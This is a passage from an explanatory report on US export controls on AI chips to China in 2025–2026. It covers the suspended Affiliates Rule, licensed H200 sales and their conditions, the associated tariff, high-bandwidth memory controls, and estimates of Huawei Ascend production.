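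Few of them will get the cards soon. NVIDIA planned to send early samples in December 2026 and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, and one of Reuters' sources said it could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. In November, Bloomberg reported that deliveries over the following months would total some tens of thousands, or about 1 per cent of the orders (covered in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*). Production capacity was limiting Chinese buyers of this card more than either government was.

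### The 50 per cent ownership rule

A chip that is too weak to need a licence for China can still need one if the buyer is on BIS's Entity List, which names companies and organisations that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters generally need a licence to sell listed buyers anything subject to the EAR, including a gaming card. Until September 2025, a listing didn't automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. For example, BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

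On 29 September 2025 BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Listed owners' stakes are added together, so the rule covers a joint venture owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. BIS based the rule on a Treasury Department rule for financial sanctions and also applied it to its list of military end users (Thompson Hine, 2025).

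The rule made it harder to avoid a listing by setting up a new company. It also required exporters to investigate who owns their customers, which can be difficult when the owners are private companies or hold their shares through several layers of subsidiaries.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On 9 October China announced new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea and agreed to a truce, under which China suspended those restrictions and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The US suspension began on 10 November and applied to listed companies' subsidiaries in every country, although the truce was only with China.

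BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule without repealing it. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted, and advised companies to use the year to find out who owned their customers. Shortly before the deadline, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) described the extension as giving the US-China trade truce more time.

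The rule was therefore still suspended in early December 2026. An exporter could sell an RTX 5090 D v2 to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company without a licence, provided it had no reason to believe the parent would receive the card.

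## December 2025 to November 2026: licensed sales of the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced on social media that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would take 25 per cent. He said AMD, Intel and other American companies would get the same terms, but he left out NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Until then BIS had applied a presumption of denial to the H200. The chip has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the government had begun licensing that summer.

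### How the government collects the 25 per cent

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the new arrangement NVIDIA first imports the chips into the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, and then exports them to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the tariff as part of the export arrangement. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips go through the United States so that the government can collect the tariff.

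Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026, under a law that allows import duties on national security grounds. It covers a narrow range of chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on those passing through to China. The tariff on an H200 declared at $30,000 would be $7,500.

The import duty has a firmer legal basis than the government's 15 per cent share of H20 revenue, because the bans on export duties and licence fees that critics cited against that deal do not cover import duties. A court could still treat it as an export duty or licence fee, since NVIDIA has little reason to import these chips except to get permission to export them. But as with the H20 deal, the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences.

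The January rule on licences makes it necessary to route the H200 through the United States, though it does not mention the tariff. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. If NVIDIA applied to ship the same chip from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would presume denial.

### Which chips qualify

A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It has to meet both tests:

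| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit. The MI325X comes so close to the TPP limit that BIS must have set that limit to include it.

By themselves, the two limits would also allow some Blackwell chips. A B200 contains two large processor dies, and a chip with only one of them would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s. BIS excluded such chips by limiting the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. NVIDIA therefore cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

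BIS did not limit interconnect bandwidth, but the applicant has to declare it, along with the capacity of the memory inside the package and the chip's peak power consumption. A laboratory has to confirm the declared interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The H200's interconnect bandwidth is 1,028 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and well above the 2022 limit of 600. BIS also left performance density out of the new test.

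The H200 combines the strengths of the two chips that NVIDIA had previously made for China. It has the full processing power of the H800 without the slow links that DeepSeek had to work around, and it reads its memory 20 per cent faster than the H20. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights at 8 bits each. Those weights do not fit in a server with eight H100s.

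### The 50 per cent cap

For a chip that meets both limits to qualify, the applicant must also certify that the sale meets a list of conditions. If the applicant neither provides the certification nor commits to submitting it before export, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

One condition caps the aggregate TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the aggregate TPP of the same model shipped to American customers for use in the United States. All H200s have the same TPP, so NVIDIA could export up to 500,000 if American customers had received one million.

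BIS counts American deliveries from the day the model went on sale until the day of the application. Because the H200 had been on sale since 2024, NVIDIA had built up a large allowance before it exported any H200s under the new policy. The allowance grows with American sales, but probably slowly, because large American customers have mostly switched to Blackwell.

The cap also keeps out chips made only for China, because it limits exports of a model to half the amount sold to American customers, which for these chips is zero.

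The cap does not limit how many chips a single Chinese company can buy or connect in one cluster, and it sets no fixed maximum on total exports. By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips. To export all of them within the cap, NVIDIA and AMD would need to have delivered at least 1.76 million H200s and MI325Xs to American customers. The companies had asked for 3,444,160 chips, which would have required 6.9 million American deliveries, so the cap alone may have ruled out much of the request.

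### Supply, testing and remote users

The applicant must also show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders for any advanced chip it makes, allowing for normal lead times. For example, NVIDIA's H200 exports to China cannot delay an American order for Blackwell chips. The exports also cannot divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

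This resembles the backlog rule in the GAIN AI Act but, unlike that bill, does not require a public announcement of each sale. BIS relies on the seller's certificate and supporting data. An American customer who suspects a delay may never learn that an export licence was the cause.

An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, but it can test a sample if it chooses the chips itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, and have no stake in any party to the sale. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. The tests can show whether a seller has misstated a chip's speed, but they can't detect whether the buyer later passes the chip on.

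Other conditions cover who uses the chips after delivery. The sale may not be for a military or military-intelligence user, for weapons of mass destruction, or for a party on the Entity List, and no such user may get remote access. The buyer must describe how it screens customers and physically protects the site.

If the buyer intends to rent the chips out, the applicant has to give BIS a list of remote users that are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have a parent company there. A Chinese cloud company therefore has to pass the names of its Chinese customers to the US government through an American supplier. Both the customers and the Chinese government probably disliked this requirement.

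Cloud companies also need BIS's agreement to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user the licence application did not name. They may not give prohibited users access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a company such as Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes its models, from releasing a model trained on licensed H200s for anyone to download. The condition would be very hard to enforce, because Alibaba owns many kinds of chips and BIS cannot tell from a model's weights which chips were used to train it. The only evidence would be the company's own records in China.

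BIS says it will routinely check the certificates "using any methods it deems appropriate". It can easily check a seller's American deliveries, but its officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. Congress was preparing to give the agency more money, with $235 million planned in a spending package, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

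### What BIS approved

On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement and before the rule was issued, NVIDIA applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made this application public almost a year later, on 19 November 2026, through the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows the committee's chairman to release them.

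The documents include a BIS summary, dated 11 May 2026, of applications since December for the H200 and the MI325X. BIS had approved 21 of them, covering about a quarter of the chips the companies had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also objected that some of NVIDIA's applications named intermediaries the committee considered possible fronts for smuggling.

Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, lists all four as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official who studies technology competition with China, called this "astonishing" in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He doubted that the Commerce Department had done any serious security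 review.

McGuire said that more than 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. The four companies' share of the approvals is 31 per cent, but nobody has published a breakdown of actual deliveries.

BIS could approve the sales despite its own ban on military users because it and the Department of War apply different tests. The Department of War lists companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, while BIS defines a military user by whether the company supports military uses of the goods. A company can therefore be on the list and still fall outside BIS's definition. But the listing is at least a warning sign, and neither BIS nor the buyers have publicly explained why it did not matter here.

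The Information, a technology publication, reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, attributes this to three people who knew about the matter. Two of them said Kessler had told staff to approve some exports over the objections of other departments.

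The Departments of State, War and Energy normally review such applications and can appeal when they disagree with BIS, so overruling an objection does not by itself break the rules. But case-by-case review only protects national security if officials are free to reject applications. The account rests on anonymous sources. The three people said the pressure came in recent months, so it may concern applications that came after the May summary.

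### From approval to delivery

An approved licence allows a company to ship a certain number of chips, but it does not oblige anyone to buy them, and China can refuse to let them in. BIS marks the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in its records. In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s and that none had received any.

Kessler told the House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

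That month The Information reported that Beijing planned to ration the chips. Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. Officials wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. The total could come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had already approved.

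By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Beijing had not approved large-volume imports, but it had let in some chips, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Small quantities also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

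US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS counts a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse as already in China, even though developers in Beijing or Shenzhen still cannot get it. Because of the shortage, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had just become NVIDIA's interim head in place of Jensen Huang, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress did not say why shipments had stopped or for how long. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, noted that NVIDIA had also excluded these sales from its forecast for the next quarter.

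A year earlier, servers cost about $35,000 for each H200 they contained. If NVIDIA charged between $25,000 and $35,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion represents roughly 69,000 to 96,000 chips sold in the quarter. The tariff would have brought the government up to $600 million, compared with about $7.5 million from its share of H20 sales a year before.

| Stage | Date | H200s and equivalents |
|---|---|---|
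| Requested | 11 May 2026 | 3,444,160 |
| Approved by BIS | 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Exported | 14 July 2026 | "minimal" |
| Sold by NVIDIA | quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 70,000 to 95,000 (estimate) |
| Held in Hong Kong | early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Received on the mainland | early November 2026 | about 10,000 each at several companies |

The first two rows include AMD's MI325X. AMD has said that it complies with export controls, but it has not said how many MI325X chips it has shipped.

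The estimate of NVIDIA's sales fits the reported deliveries to the mainland fairly well, but not the reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times NVIDIA's estimated sales. NVIDIA may not have recorded most of them as sold, perhaps because customers would not pay until Beijing let the chips in. The 600,000 figure, which comes from anonymous sources, may also be too high.

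The number of licensed H200s that Chinese companies have installed and put to use is unknown. It cannot exceed the number on the mainland, which was probably no more than 100,000 in November, or about a tenth of the number approved.

One likely reason for NVIDIA's halt is that chips were already waiting in Hong Kong, so there was no point in sending more. Another is pressure from Washington. On the day Kress announced the halt, NVIDIA set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks. The company later said that its licences had come with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

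The halt does not affect the chips that have already left the United States. Beijing could still admit them, and if it did, Chinese companies would gain several times as many H200s as they had received by November. BIS could try to prevent this by suspending the licences, but it has not said it would.

### The case for selling

The Trump administration argued that the chips it was allowing were generations behind the best, which somewhat overstated the gap. When it made the decision, the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell. A chip's age also matters less to Chinese developers than whether they can get a better one, and AsiaOne reported that Chinese alternatives still could not match some of the H200's capabilities.

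Huang argued, as he had over the H20, that a closed market protects Huawei, while licensed sales keep Chinese developers on American technology and preserve American influence. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country". He was still defending licensed sales in December, after he had left the company, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

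At $30,000 each, the 879,868 approved chips would have earned NVIDIA and AMD about $26 billion, and the government $6.6 billion from the tariff. American chip makers spend much of their income on developing new chips, so the sales would also have helped them stay ahead.

Events in 2026 weakened Huang's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Many Chinese companies wanted the H200, but Beijing wanted to avoid that dependence. Its reported plan to steer inference to domestic suppliers gave Huawei and its Chinese competitors much of the protected market that Huang had warned of, even though the United States was approving sales.

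Huang could answer that repeated US chip restrictions since 2022 may have made Beijing more determined. That is plausible, but it gives little reason to think that licences issued in 2026 could undo the effect of restrictions already imposed.

### The case against selling

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers and Huang's company, Nvidia, sold chips to them, so both men had commercial reasons for their positions.

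Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in January, when BIS published the rule, did not think China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI industry and armed forces. On this view, China's lack of chips is a main reason for the American lead, and selling them would reduce that lead.

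The approvals allow an estimate of how much computing power was at stake. If all the approved chips were H200s, their aggregate TPP would be

879,868 × 15,832 = 13.9 billion

and somewhat more if some were MI325Xs. NVIDIA's estimated H20 sales in 2024 come to between 1.0 and 1.5 million chips at the usual price, with an aggregate TPP of 2.4 to 3.6 billion. The approvals therefore covered four to six times as much processing power as all the H20s NVIDIA sold that year.

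The approved H200s had a total memory bandwidth of about 4.2 billion gigabytes per second, compared with between 4 and 6 billion for the H20s. The H200 licences would therefore have added a great deal to China's capacity for training and reading prompts, but only roughly as much as one year of H20 sales to its capacity for generating text. This makes Beijing's preference for using H200s in training look sensible.

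The actual increase was much smaller. Even 100,000 H200s on the mainland would have an aggregate TPP of only 1.6 billion. The chips are still useful to the companies that got them, since 10,000 H200s have nearly five times the processing power of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3. Critics of the policy were right about what BIS had been prepared to allow. Sales did not reach that level in 2026, mostly because of Beijing's actions, and the conditions in the January rule probably contributed little.

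The two sides also disagree about what a refusal would achieve. If Chinese factories could soon make enough good chips, keeping H200s out would delay developers only briefly, and American companies would lose the market. If domestic production remained limited, China could not replace the imported chips with its own. Mainland prices in October suggest that replacements were scarce at the time.

### Congress and the January rule

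The main bill aimed at these sales is Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which he and six other Republicans introduced in December 2025 (Ripon Advance, *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*). It would write the licence requirement for advanced chips into law. The administration would have to notify Congress before AI chips are exported to China and other adversaries, and Congress could block the sale, a power similar to the one it already has over large arms sales.

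Roll Call's *chip export bill advances in house foreign affairs* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present, despite opposition within the White House. The committee also voted 47 to 0 to approve a bill commissioning a report on China's AI capabilities.

Mast presented his bill as a way to make sure officials consider national security. It would mainly give Congress advance notice of a sale, and would not ban the H200. In 2026, by contrast, the public learned of the approvals six months after BIS had counted them. Congress would still find it difficult to block a sale the president supported, because he could veto a resolution to block it.

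The House later added the act to its defence bill, but the act had not become law by early December 2026. On 4 December, Mast and John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

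The January policy therefore still stands. When Mast released the licence records on 19 November, two days after NVIDIA announced its halt, the Commerce Department cited the January rule as the basis for its H200 decisions and said it held applicants to "significant additional national security-related requirements". A company that meets the conditions can still apply to sell H200s or MI325Xs to China and get a case-by-case review, but it also needs a customer that Beijing will allow to import them.

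## December 2024 to late 2026: high-bandwidth memory and Chinese-made chips

Chinese developers that can't get enough NVIDIA chips can buy AI accelerators from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies. Factories in China can make the processors for these accelerators, but the designers have depended on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), cites this dependence and states the aim of slowing China's efforts to produce AI chips at home.

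### Bandwidth per square millimetre

The rule added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area. According to BIS, all HBM then in production exceeded this threshold. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's note, equates the threshold with HBM2, the second generation of HBM. The table gives typical figures, with approximate areas.

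| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| HBM3E stack | about 1,200 | 121 | about 10 |
| GDDR7 chip (gaming cards) | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |

BIS limited bandwidth per unit of area because a limit on each stack's bandwidth alone would have let designers use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Ordinary memory is far below the threshold, so the rule does not restrict the memory in phones and gaming cards.

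Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings Korean-made HBM under US law. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese buyers, but a presumption of approval to those for plants in China whose owners are headquartered elsewhere. A licence exception also lets American and allied companies send memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to packaging plants in China owned by American or allied companies. HBM2 is the only type in the table that qualifies.

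The control applies only to HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, the limits on the finished chip apply instead. In early 2025 a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM, but could no longer buy the same memory for a Chinese processor.

A designer can't easily replace HBM with ordinary memory. The H100 gets its 3,350 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth from five stacks of HBM. Matching that bandwidth with GDDR7 would take about 26 chips on a circuit board, each with its own wiring to the edge of the processor. Without HBM, a Chinese factory that can make a good processor may still be unable to produce a good accelerator.

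### How memory makers build HBM

An HBM maker etches thousands of tiny holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It then grinds the wafers, the discs of silicon that hold the dies, down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and stacks eight or twelve dies on top of a control die. Finally, a packaging company mounts the stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring.

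One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 95 per cent chance of success, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, but only 54 per cent of twelve-layer stacks do. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* nevertheless described stacking as less challenging than making the DRAM dies themselves on a modern process.

US controls cover the tools for some of these steps. According to the AI research group Epoch AI, China needs a licence to buy the machines that fill the holes with copper, but not those that bond the layers. It needs a licence to buy machines for etching the holes from the American company Lam Research, but not from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Three Chinese toolmakers, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing machines for assembling stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry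 gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

### Stockpiles and Chinese memory

Chinese companies bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory before the control took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks in the last months of 2024. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight such stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before manufacturing losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Smugglers have supplied more, but Epoch AI calls its estimate of that trade highly speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

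China's main hope of replacing imports is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. CXMT delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025, when analysts considered it three to four years behind the leading companies (DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*). Mass production then fell behind schedule. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed the delay to technical barriers and government pressure to use Chinese suppliers. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported that CXMT had moved the project to the second half of the year. On 25 November, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

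Estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity differ by a factor of two. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that CXMT is shifting about 20 per cent of its output, or roughly 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM3. The industry newspaper ET News gave the same percentage, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects only 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The higher estimate seems to refer to the capacity CXMT is converting, and the lower one to the capacity it will have in operation by the end of 2026.

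The disagreement matters little for 2026, because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. For 2027 it could mean a difference of hundreds of thousands of chips.

Huawei has also designed its new chip, the Ascend 950, around the shortage. One version, the 950PR, has 128 gigabytes of Huawei memory with a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts, where memory bandwidth matters less. The other version, the 950DT, is for generating answers and has up to 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, the same as the H20. Downing notes that Huawei has not named the supplier of its HBM.

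### SMIC and the number of Ascend chips

The processors come mostly from SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and creates more defects. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for NVIDIA's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell.

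SMIC does not publish its yield of AI chips, the share that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's had risen to nearly 40 per cent. Huawei has since changed the design in a way that should help. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres and the 950 has two of about 400. If defects are scattered at random, the yield falls exponentially with the area of the die, so at a defect rate that spoils 60 per cent of the larger dies,

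0.40^(400 ÷ 665) = 0.58

of the smaller ones would work. Each wafer also holds more of them, so the number of good dies per wafer rises about 2.4 times.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 vary widely. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times had reported a plan for 400,000. Epoch AI estimates that the company produced 800,000. Epoch AI's figure is probably higher partly because it includes chips containing foreign dies. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

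Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. The table divides them by the source of their memory. The last column uses Epoch AI's method to convert them to H100 equivalents by processing power.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
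| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei would lose about 14 per cent of this total if Chinese HBM did not arrive in time, and Downing's report suggests it may not have. Without the foreign HBM, which is now running out, Huawei would lose more than 40 per cent.

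Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80 per cent of China's AI computing power, so the country's total would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The rest comes from companies such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which compete with Huawei for the same memory. NVIDIA's output for 2026 is an estimated 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, or 6 per cent at the top of the uncertainty range.

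However, NVIDIA sells to the whole world, so this comparison makes China's supply look smaller than it is for Chinese developers. It is more useful to compare Huawei's output with the H200s licensed for China. The 879,868 H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026 have about as much processing power as everything Huawei was expected to make that year, so they would have roughly doubled what was available from Huawei alone if Beijing had let them all in.

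Huawei also does better on memory bandwidth than on processing power. The 1.5 million chips have the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give 200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per $1,000, the same as NVIDIA's much stronger B300 at $40,000.

### Linking hundreds of weaker chips

A single Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. Huawei compensates by using its fastest links to connect far more chips than NVIDIA does. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The figures for memory, computing power and electricity in the table are SemiAnalysis estimates from April 2025.

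| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Link speed per chip, each way (GB/s) | 400 | 900 |
| Electricity (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

The Huawei system has 1.7 times the processing power and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of the Blackwell system, but uses 3.9 times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. The comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic, which favours Huawei. Blackwell chips run twice as fast at 8 bits and faster still at 4, while the 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format that many developers now use.

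The extra electricity a CloudMatrix needs is affordable. Matching one NVIDIA rack's 16-bit performance takes 60 per cent of a CloudMatrix, and that share draws about 335 kilowatts, 190 more than the rack. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference adds about $133,000 a year, while the rack itself costs roughly $3 million. A country that can build power stations quickly can supply the extra power. Chips are scarcer, and a full CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many as the rack, each with its own HBM.

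Huawei also needs longer links. Copper cables are enough within a rack, but it has to connect its racks with optical fibre, whose transmitters use power and break down more often than copper. Every chip in the CloudMatrix can still send data to any other at full speed.

Huawei gave this up in its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026. It joins 8,192 Ascend 950s, which together have the 8-bit processing power of about 23 GB200 racks. The chips sit in racks of 64, and data for a distant chip passes through several shared layers of the network. Huawei's advertised link speed is therefore the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive at a much lower rate. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge this.

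Good software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, much as DeepSeek did on the H800. Mixture-of-experts models suit large systems because each chip can hold just a few experts. But Huawei's programming tools are less mature than NVIDIA's. Huawei aims for its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

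Huawei executive Eric Xu has conceded that a single Ascend chip can't match an NVIDIA chip, but says the SuperPoDs are the most powerful systems in the world and will remain so for years. IEEE ComSoc, which reported his remarks, named power consumption as the SuperPoDs' weakness. NVIDIA is also catching up in total memory bandwidth, where Huawei leads. A rack of 72 Rubin chips, due in the second half of 2026, will have about 1,580 terabytes per second, more than a CloudMatrix.

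### The foundry rule and its narrowing

US rules already prohibited the kind of purchase that supplied the TSMC dies in the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. A foundry, or contract chip factory, can't easily tell from a design and an order how fast the finished chip will be or who will end up with it.

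BIS responded in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule, which requires factories to presume that chips made on an advanced process are controlled AI chips. The factory or an approved packaging company can rebut this presumption by attesting that the product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, even if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. A manufacturer can estimate the transistor count from the die sizes and the process, without knowing how the chip works. The limit separates most phone chips (Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors) from large AI chips.

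The rule's weak point was its reliance on the packaging company's word. A Chinese company could set up a firm in a third country, order the dies through it and have them packaged nearby. In August 2026 a member of the House was still asking the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

On 19 November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to rebut the presumption for chips from designers it has not approved or authorised. It did so in the same rule that created the licence for data centres serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains that the remaining options depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS aimed the change at designers in places that need a licence for advanced chips. These now include Singapore and Malaysia, where a front company could previously have passed for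 an ordinary start-up.

Honest designers in those countries and their suppliers also have fewer options. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported South Korean worries that Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies would lose business, because the approved packagers had offered a quick route for orders from third countries.

### The warning about using Ascend chips

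BIS has also tried to limit who uses Huawei's chips. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it published guidance warning that anyone using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risked breaking US law. Huawei had probably designed these chips with American software or had them made on American equipment, and it had no licence for either. General Prohibition 10 of the export rules bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item that they know was produced or supplied in violation of those rules.

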